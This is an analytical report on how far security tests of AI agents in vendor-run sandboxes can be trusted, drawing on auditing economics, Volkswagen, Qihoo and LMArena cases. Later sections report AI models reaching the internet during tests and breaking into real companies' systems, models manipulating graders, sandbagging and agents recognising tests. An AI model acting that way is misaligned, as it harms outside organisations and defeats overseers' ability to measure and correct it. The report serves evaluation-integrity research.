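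Being able to detect falsification helps the decision-maker considerably. Perez-Richet and Skreta also analyse a technology that reveals exactly how the tested party falsifies. In a version with only good and bad candidates, the designer adds intermediate grades that the decision-maker accepts only if she sees no falsification, so a candidate who cheats can't be accepted with one. With the best such test, the decision-maker gets at least half the benefit of full information, even if faking takes no effort or money.

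The person judging the candidates gets the whole benefit if she can commit in advance to rejecting any who falsify. A customer could write such a rule into a contract. But detection is imperfect in practice, and a strict rule would also punish an owner whose connector had simply broken.

### If the owner can choose the test

An owner that can choose an easy test and withhold bad results may not need to falsify anything. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who at first knows no more about a product's quality than buyers do. The seller privately picks a test, sees the result and decides whether to disclose it. Tests sometimes produce no usable result, so a seller with a bad result can claim to have none, and buyers can't tell the difference. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result, and they pay what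 the product is worth on average given what they know.

In equilibrium, the seller chooses the test and disclosure rule that give buyers the lowest opinion of a product with no published result. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle. It tends to produce simple pass/fail certificates with a pass mark that is too low.

For example, suppose a product's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and 20% of tests produce no usable result. The model then gives a pass mark of about 31. Buyers pay about 65 for a product with a certificate and 31 for one without. The seller gets 50 on average, the same as without any testing. Prices would be closest to true values with a pass mark of about 57.

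A seller can't profitably stick to 57, because buyers can't see which test a seller without a certificate took. If buyers expected the harder test, they would pay about 35 for a product without a certificate, since many decent products would fail. A seller could then secretly take the easier test, collect 65 after a pass and 35 after a failure, and average nearly 52. Buyers anticipate this, so sellers lose the advantage but still take the easier test. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a regulator can fix this by banning certificates with pass marks below the most informative level. Sellers then choose that level. If testing is costly, a somewhat higher minimum can also reduce total spending on tests, because fewer sellers take them.

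The model fits quite well when an owner tests its agent privately and publishes only a favourable certificate, because an owner with no result to show can plausibly say that testing isn't finished. But buyers in the model know how hard the test was once they see the certificate, whereas a customer who reads that the purchasing agent resisted 98% of attacks may not know that the sandbox lacked a connector. Owners of easy sandboxes can therefore mislead buyers in a way that the model's sellers can't. A minimum standard for sandboxes would help only if somebody could verify that a sandbox met it.

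DeMarzo and colleagues also consider sellers who already know something about their products that buyers don't. In one type of equilibrium, sellers with favourable information choose harder tests to distinguish themselves from the others. An owner with a strong agent might do the same by letting the tester choose the environment, provided customers can tell that the test is harder.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

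The best experimental evidence on paying inspectors differently comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied these audits with the state's environmental regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

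The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the others in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
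- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very good ones.

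Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Bazerman and colleagues, whom the study cites, argue that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Whether or not this was true of these auditors, different incentives made them report much more accurately.

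The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old system, mainly by polluting water less. This result is less certain than the one about reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came mostly from plants far above it.

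The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, a back-checked auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency.

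### What could carry over to AI agents

Random assignment and central payment look the easiest to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run a fund to select and pay assessors. They suggest that leading AI companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. A firm that sells a purchasing agent has no such budget, so an insurer or a group of large customers might have to organise a smaller version. There are also far fewer qualified agent testers than pollution auditors, and each new tester has to learn how the agent works. Randomly assigning a tester from a list of three firms would still stop an owner from shopping around.

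Paying for accuracy is harder in security testing. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings pointed to an error or a lie. But two security testers may get different results because one is better at inventing attacks, and a bonus for agreement would penalise the more skilful tester for finding something the other missed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which the person paying for the inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In an agent evaluation, this could mean hiding flaws and paying testers according to how many they find.

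Accurate reports also help only if someone acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the sample plants that submitted audits. It reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those plants reduced their pollution the most. If customers buy the purchasing agent regardless of its test results, the owner has little reason to fix the agent, even if the tester is more truthful.

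Back-checks most directly address the problem of owners making the sandbox easier. Plants in both groups knew the audit date in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the day and an honest auditor would measure clean smoke. An owner who tightens a filter before the tester arrives does much the same. In a back-check of a sandbox, a second tester would repeat some of the same attacks, without notice, on the configuration that customers use. The tester would need access that many owners will resist giving, and a record of any updates since the first test.

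With the invented figures from earlier, the chance of being caught must exceed 25% to deter the owner. A 20% chance of such a visit would therefore not be enough, even if the second tester always spotted the softening. Either the rate of visits would have to rise above 25% or *L* would have to exceed $25 million. The tester faces more risk, because one that approved ten soft sandboxes a year would have an 89% chance of a back-check on at least one of them.

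## Have tested parties rigged their tests before?

Companies in other industries have rigged tests, sometimes with much less control over the test than a sandbox owner has. Volkswagen's case is unusually well documented because the company signed a long statement of facts as part of its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must include results from a standard emissions test. In the test, a driver follows a published sequence of speeds while the car's wheels turn on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory. Regulators controlled the sequence and the pollution limits, but Volkswagen controlled the car, including the software that ran its emission controls.

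In 2006, Volkswagen supervisors realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that met a stricter American limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and also attracted enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the published test, ran the emission controls fully during it and weakened them on the road. According to the EPA's notice to the company, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

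Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising a test, partly by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

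Outsiders noticed the difference by measuring the same cars in a laboratory and on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five routes in California. Two were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed. In the California regulator's laboratory, the two Volkswagens emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, within the limit of about 0.04 grams. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car mostly complied on the road, but emitted about ten times the limit in hilly country.

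Thompson and colleagues also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 grams, about 16 times its laboratory result, but it met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on. The car would have passed a road test that used only those stretches, so a more realistic test helps only if it covers enough of the conditions users meet.

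The measurements didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Employees learned of the results in March 2014 and for 17 months gave regulators false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. The regulators ran more tests, asked increasingly specific questions and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. The company admitted the deception the following month. A large gap can have an innocent cause. The faulty prompt-injection benchmark that Shaw audited was wrong by a factor of 18, similar to the gap for these cars, and nobody had intended to deceive.

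Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of about $11 billion for customers and a pollution fund. In April 2014, employees had told a supervisor what the company might have to pay if regulators discovered the software, but he and other supervisors still chose to conceal it. A large penalty can deter a company from cheating, but it can also give a company that has already cheated a reason to hide it.

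Regulators then changed their tests. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Since September 2017, new models in the European Union have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The European Commission had been working on road tests since 2007, before the scandal, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023).

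The European rules set higher limits on the road than in the laboratory because portable equipment is less precise. A diesel car could at first emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The Commission later cut the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, tested about 90 cars approved under the new rules, and all of them met the road limits. Most older diesels it tested had emitted far more than their laboratory limits, in some cases several grams per kilometre. The Centre was assessing its own institution's policy, but the improvement is too large to dismiss for that reason.

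Road tests also give the tester more freedom, which a biased tester could abuse. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) warns against driving so extreme that it decides whether a car passes or fails. An owner whose agent failed an unusual attack might likewise object that the test was too extreme, so it helps if the owner and tester agree beforehand on which attacks are fair.

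### Qihoo 360's antivirus software

An antivirus test resembles an agent security test more closely, because the tester exposes a product to attacks and counts how many it stops. In 2015, the joint statement *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting products for testing that "behaved significantly differently" from those its customers got. The three testing laboratories revoked every certification and ranking they had awarded the company that year.

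The product had four detection engines. Every copy that Qihoo submitted had an engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on and Qihoo's own QVM engine switched off, according to the part of the statement reproduced in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*. Customers' copies had the opposite settings by default. BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015) reports that the laboratories found most customers didn't change them. The laboratories judged that the default settings would give "a considerably lower level of protection" and more false alarms, as quoted in The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015).

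Qihoo confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests, according to the laboratories. It also acknowledged adjusting other settings for the tests, such as directing the product's online lookups to servers nearer the laboratories. Some copies with the test settings were on pages of Qihoo's website that appeared to be public, so a tester who downloaded the product there, thinking customers did the same, would have received the wrong version.

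Qihoo called the charges "without merit", according to Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat*. It said it had declared its settings when it submitted the product, and it denied giving the laboratories different software from what its customers received. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that the company also stopped taking part in the three laboratories' tests. Qihoo's defence is compatible with the main finding. Most customers never changed the settings, so the same program could still protect them less well than the test suggested.

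Qihoo replied by accusing two rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of similar practices. AV-Comparatives found flags bearing the names of several test laboratories in products those companies had submitted, according to BetaNews. The laboratories later concluded that Tencent's products contained optimisations "clearly designed to improve their ratings", as quoted in Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. Virus Bulletin revoked Tencent's certifications for 2015 and promised stricter controls on everyone it tested, according to iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*.

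AV-TEST's later results for Qihoo show which engines were used. *Qihoo 360* lists two entries for the same version of one product in October 2017. With the default engine, the product scored 1 for protection. With engines from Avira and Bitdefender switched on, it scored 4 and earned a certificate. Its performance and usability scores were the same in both entries. A tester of the purchasing agent could likewise run the attacks twice, once with the mail filter on the sandbox's settings and once with it on the settings that customers get.

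### Meta's models on LMArena

In April 2025, much as Qihoo had done, Meta let LMArena's visitors judge a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick instead of the one it released.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found a subtler problem on the same site, then widely known as Chatbot Arena. LMArena let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the score they liked best. In comparisons they sampled from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks.

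Choosing the best score inflates it even if every test is fair. Suppose a company tests *N* versions and version *k* gets a measured score *b*ₖ, which is partly luck. If the scores vary and have the same average in the long run, then for any *N* of 2 or more,

E[max(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)] > E[*b*ₖ],

where E means the average over many repetitions and *n* equals *N*. The company publishes the left-hand side, and readers take it for the right-hand side. If luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average.

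Singh, Nan and colleagues checked this on the real site by secretly entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four competitors between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine competitors between them. The size of Meta's advantage is still unknown, because the researchers tested only two pairs and could not see the private scores of Meta's models. Their simulations don't provide a reliable estimate either. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, although testing more versions should increase the gain.

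The researchers also trained models on data from the site. Raising the share of this data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Companies with many models on the site received more of this data, so private testing could help them tune their models as well as choose among them.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and their argument about choosing the best score doesn't depend on who makes it. LMArena allowed the private tests, which makes them harder to call cheating. The paper acknowledges that the problems may have come from a series of concessions to large companies. It recommends that LMArena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company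 can test at once, perhaps to three.

An owner could do the same in a security test without altering the sandbox. Suppose it submits 20 identical copies of the purchasing agent to 150 attacks each, and every attack has a 10% chance of success. On average, 15 attacks would succeed against each copy, but only 8 or 9 would succeed against the luckiest copy. The owner could publish that copy's attack success rate of about 6%. A fresh test of the same copy would give about 10%, so a customer should ask whether the published result came from the test that the owner used to choose that copy.

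### How well does the comparison fit AI agents?

None of these companies made a sandbox less challenging for an AI agent's security test, so their cases apply to agents only by analogy. The table compares these cases with an outside test of the purchasing agent in its owner's sandbox.

| | Volkswagen | Qihoo 360 | Maverick on LMArena | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | Regulators | Laboratories | Visitors to the site | Tester, within the sandbox's limits |
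| Who supplied the product? | Volkswagen | Qihoo | Meta | Owner |
| Who ran the test environment? | Volkswagen and regulators | Laboratories | LMArena | Owner |
| Who could test the ordinary product? | Anyone with a car and the equipment | Anyone who installed it | Anyone who downloaded it | Customers, or outsiders with permission |

Like the other companies, the owner of the purchasing agent supplies the product being tested, so it can give the tester a stricter filter than customers get. Because it also owns the sandbox, it can instead alter the mock bank, remove a mail connector or edit the logs, while leaving the agent exactly as customers will use it. The other companies didn't need to tamper with the test itself. Volkswagen changed how the car behaved while the dynamometer gave accurate readings, and Qihoo changed its product's settings but not the laboratories' malware. Checking that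 the tester has the same product that customers get would have exposed Qihoo, but it would miss changes to the sandbox.

A sandbox owner can also recognise a test more easily than Volkswagen's software could, because the owner already knows which account is the tester's. The software had to detect a test from the steering wheel and other signs, and it was sometimes wrong.

A skilled tester has one advantage over the car regulators, because the tester doesn't have to publish the attacks in advance. Agent tests that rely on a public benchmark such as AgentDojo lose much of this advantage, because owners can prepare for its tasks and attacks, just as Volkswagen prepared for the published sequence of speeds.

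Outsiders would have more trouble discovering the deception. Researchers could drive a Volkswagen on a public road, and antivirus laboratories could install the version that customers used. But the purchasing agent works inside customers' mail and payment systems, where an uninvited test could break the law. Even if a tester found that attacks succeeded five times as often in real use, the owner could blame the difference on the choice of attacks.

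A private tester usually can't stop an owner from selling its agent either. American regulators could keep Volkswagen's new models off the market, and the company confessed after they applied that pressure. The antivirus laboratories could only withdraw their certificates, and Qihoo responded by leaving their tests. A large customer may have more power than the tester if it refuses to buy until the owner explains a discrepancy.

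The three cases can't show how often owners cheat, because only cheating that somebody noticed is on record. Volkswagen had been selling its cars in the United States for more than five years when road tests raised questions about their emissions, although anyone with the right equipment could have measured them. The owner of an agent sandbox may be the only party that can compare the test with real use, so a lack of public scandals would be weak evidence that owners are honest.

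## Is a sandbox more reliable when someone other than the owner runs it?

A customer who distrusts the vendor of the purchasing agent could insist that an outside firm build and run the sandbox. That firm has no agent to sell, so it has much less reason to leave out a mail connector or tighten a filter, although it may still want to please a vendor that pays it. An outside firm's sandbox can also go badly wrong by accident, as four of the largest AI companies found out in 2026.

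### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular is a security company in Tel Aviv that simulates computer networks and tests how well AI models can attack them. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a piece of secret information, the flag. For these and other misuse tests, AI companies often turn off some of the model's safeguards, which is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

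On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude got online from within, or while interacting with, an environment that another company, Irregular, had built, and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was open and neither company knew.

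Four of the six runs affected the same real organisation, which shared its name with the fictional target. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the remaining run, it failed to reach the fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

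Anthropic's review used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while preparing material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, but found nothing else as serious. So at least one of Irregular's tests had an open internet connection about six months before anyone noticed.

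The other companies disclosed their cases separately. OpenAI said on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta said the next day that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Meta later found the model had also changed a website's database.

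Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. A Google vice-president said the model stopped in all three cases, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google considered a public announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

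### What Irregular said and changed

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosed incidents to a company name that its engineers had picked and believed was fictional. Their background check had missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses where it should look for the target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The company typically has to finish its tests in 48 to 72 hours. According to EconoTimes, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later told Bloomberg that the company had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, and he mentioned time pressure.

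The matching name explains only part of this, because the fault common to Anthropic's first three incidents was the open connection. Anthropic says the incidents came from different fictional scenarios, and only one involved a real company with the target's name.

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and added safeguards. It is expanding manual review of what models do and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree on each test's setup with the customer in writing and to recheck fictional names before every run. It has promised a white paper on safe testing, which had no publication date as of early November.

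An open internet connection can make a score too high or too low. An agent may find answers online, as some did in CAISI's tests, and look more capable than it is. Or it may spend hours attacking a real company's systems, which contain no flag. A scorer that checks only for the flag would record that run as a failure, even if the agent had broken into a live database. The six escapes were about 0.004% of the 141,006 runs, so they would hardly have affected an average score, and looking at the scores would not have revealed them.

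The four companies also shared a tester, so its mistake affected all of them. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four separate breakouts would mainly be evidence about the models, whereas one badly configured environment is a problem of managing suppliers. Suppose every sandbox has a 5% chance of a serious fault. If four companies use separate sandboxes, there is a 19% chance that at least one is faulty, but only a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they share a sandbox, both chances are 5%. Sharing makes a fault less likely overall, but the companies can no longer detect one by noticing that one company's results differ from the others'.

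### Tasks and scorers can be wrong too

A well-isolated sandbox can still contain a bad test. Some tasks can't be solved as designed because a file is missing, a machine doesn't respond or the scorer rejects correct answers. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta whether anyone had established that its model's task could be solved as designed. An unsolvable task can affect safety as well as the score. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the intended target. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests to see what a model does when there is no solution inside the permitted area.

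Even well-known benchmarks can contain many flawed tests. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. The share for the whole benchmark could be much lower, since the figure covers only the audited problems.

Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the opposite error, in which an agent gets credit for work it hasn't done. They built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight influential agent benchmarks. The agent solved none of the tasks, but Buntz reports that it scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It got about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer. The researchers blame poor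 isolation between the agent and the software that grades it.

The team designed its agent to cheat, so these scores don't show how much ordinary agents' results are inflated. But some ordinary models also cheat. METR found in 2025 that older models manipulated the grading, and did so in every run on some tasks where they could see the scoring function.

Errors from unsolvable tasks and weak scorers can also cancel out. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 tasks are impossible. An agent that solves 56 of the other 70 succeeds on 80% of the solvable tasks but scores only 56%. If it also fools the scorer on 24 of the impossible tasks, its score rises to 80%. That matches its real success rate on the solvable tasks, but only by accident, and 24 of the 80 recorded successes are false. In a dangerous-capability test, the impossible tasks alone would have made the agent look safer than it is, while a weak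 scorer alone would have made it look more dangerous.

Hijacking tests can have similar faults, like those Shaw found, and an honest outside firm could make such mistakes as easily as the vendor.

### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that suspects it is in a test may be more careful than it would be in real use. It could also underperform to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Either behavior would make the result unreliable, and in a dangerous-capability test, both would make the agent look safer.

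For UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers tested OpenClaw, the agent that the *LivePI* study also tested. They put it in a sandbox, blocked outside network access except for a connection to language models, and told it to find out how and why someone had deployed it. The agent worked out that it was in a test sandbox, identified UK AISI by name, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. It also used a list of more than a thousand model names to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

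The researchers had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show that a purchasing agent would do this while paying invoices. It does show how many clues an experienced tester can leave behind. Removing them all may not help, because an empty environment can itself look like a test, as UK AISI points out. A mailbox with no history and three tidy suppliers would be an example.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make tests harder to recognise. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and simulates the tested model's surroundings. They then showed the tested model a transcript of a test and one of real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test half the time. When the test was made with standard Petri,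 Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 10% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

The researchers next had the simulator draft several versions of each step, revise them using the tested model's criticism and keep the most convincing one. Sonnet then mistook the test for real use 26% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 6% of the time. A model that can pick out a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so these results are closer to an upper limit on how often models recognize tests in practice. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of runs, which is closer to a lower limit.

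Making the tests more realistic changed the results. The original tests often made a harmful request openly, and Sonnet refused. In the more realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work from a plausible source, and Sonnet went along with it more often. GPT-5.5, however, showed less worrying behaviour in the realistic tests. These tests measured a model's general conduct rather than its response to prompt injection, but a poisoned invoice also depends on looking routine. An obviously artificial one could make the purchasing agent seem safer than it is. The more realistic scenarios also drifted from what the researchers had set out to test, especially with GPT-5.5.

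In the incidents at Irregular, models made the reverse mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic at first accepted Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation, but revised that judgement after rerunning its Mythos 5 model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making the internet look more clearly real had little effect on the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

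Anthropic then simulated the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated, so they might stop on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing when it was false, so a tester can't safely dismiss the 30% rate. Anthropic is also cautious about how far the results apply outside simulations.

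### Why a tester's copy may be less realistic

Owners can make tests realistic more easily because they already have the real software. In a second experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside coding tools that developers use, such as Claude Code. For Sonnet, the share of comparisons that the test won rose from 9% to 21%. For four other models it reached only 2% or 3%, so real software helped but did not solve the problem. Anyone can get these coding tools, but an outside firm would need the vendor's permission to use the software around the purchasing agent. Without permission, the firm would have to write a substitute from documentation, and it might miss an old connector that a thief would use.

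Strict isolation can also make a test less realistic. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that real attackers usually have the internet, so a cyber test without it may not represent a realistic threat. Irregular, which has an interest in defending its methods, makes the same argument for controlled access. If the purchasing agent normally checks suppliers' websites, a sealed sandbox can't show whether a malicious website would fool it. An owner must also choose between isolation and realism, but it may already have an internal copy of those sites. OpenAI acknowledges that some evaluations are impractical for outsiders to run because of the access or infrastructure they need.

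A vendor's slightly biased sandbox can be more accurate than an outside firm's unbiased but incomplete copy. Suppose attacks on the purchasing agent succeed 10% of the time in real use. A vendor that has made its test slightly easier for the agent might measure 8%, while a firm that has unknowingly left out two connectors might measure 5%.

The customer sees only one of these figures and can't tell how much the vendor has softened its sandbox, which is a good reason to prefer the firm. The firm's mistakes also aren't especially likely to favour the vendor. They might partly cancel out over many tests, but a customer choosing one agent may have only one test to rely on.

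### Who checks the tester?

UK AISI ran into a similar problem in July, in a test on its own simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The test went wrong even though a government institute has no product to protect. But the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

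The institute also published the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection, and committed to an independent review. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* contrasts this with Irregular's account, which gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the publication that an outsider could not test anything in Irregular's account. On 7 August, Martin (2026) had reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's cases became public six weeks later. Until then, anyone relying on those tests of Gemini would have had little chance of learning that the environment was faulty.

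Anthropic discovered Irregular's mistake because it had transcripts of its own models' runs. An owner can therefore usefully check a tester's work, but it isn't impartial, because it has little reason to report a fault that helped its agent pass.

Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These protect the public and Anthropic, but a customer can't tell from them whether a score is right. A commentary in SC Media argues that "independence alone does not create assurance" and proposes that buyers be able to ask whether their own test used a configuration later found to be faulty.

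If an outside firm runs the purchasing agent's sandbox, the vendor loses the chance to make the test easier, which matters when a $10 million contract depends on the result. The firm can still make honest mistakes, and the customer now depends on its competence as well. The firm should have to show that its network was closed where it was meant to be, that someone had solved each task in the intended way, and that the agent had the tools and permissions it has in real use.

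## What can a tester check in a sandbox it does not control?

If the purchasing agent's vendor refuses to let anyone else rebuild its mailboxes and accounting system, the tester has to use the vendor's sandbox or turn down the job. A tester who uses the sandbox can still learn a good deal without special hardware, mostly by comparing it with something the vendor doesn't control.

### Comparing the sandbox with the live system

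The tester can first ask for a list of everything the live agent uses and a list of everything in the sandbox. Each should cover the model version, the instructions to the model, the tools, the mail connectors, the payment limits, the filters and the kinds of data in the mailbox. For every difference, the tester notes the reason for it and whether the difference makes attacks harder. If the live agent reads mail through six connectors and the sandbox has five, the tester can ask for the sixth or state in its findings that nobody tested it.

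*Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments), recommends that anyone who adjusts a test while running it record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The guide leaves the configuration of agent sandboxes to other documents, but a tester can apply the same advice to sandboxes by keeping an inventory of differences.

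An inventory is good at catching honest mistakes, because an owner who has forgotten about a broken connector has no reason to leave it off the list of live connectors. But a dishonest owner could leave it off both lists, so the tester should compare the live list with the customer manual, the release notes and the customer administrator's settings page. Even an unchecked list has some value, because the owner has made a specific statement that a customer may later be able to prove false.

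The tester can also compare fingerprints of any part of the sandbox that consists of files. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. The owner hands over the files that define the sandbox, the tester builds a copy on its own machine, and they compare fingerprints. If someone tightened the mail filter after the handover, the fingerprints of its configuration will differ. The owner can also supply fingerprints of the filter's settings in the live system and in the sandbox, so the tester can check whether the settings match without reading them.

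Many mismatches have harmless causes. Two builds from the same files can differ because a build may record the time or download the latest version of a package. The owner can prevent many of these differences by fixing the package versions in advance, but the tester has to track down the rest. Matching codes are weaker evidence if the owner's machine computed them, because the owner could report the right code while running something else. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running, is one response to that problem. If the owner keeps the model secret, the tester can't rebuild it.

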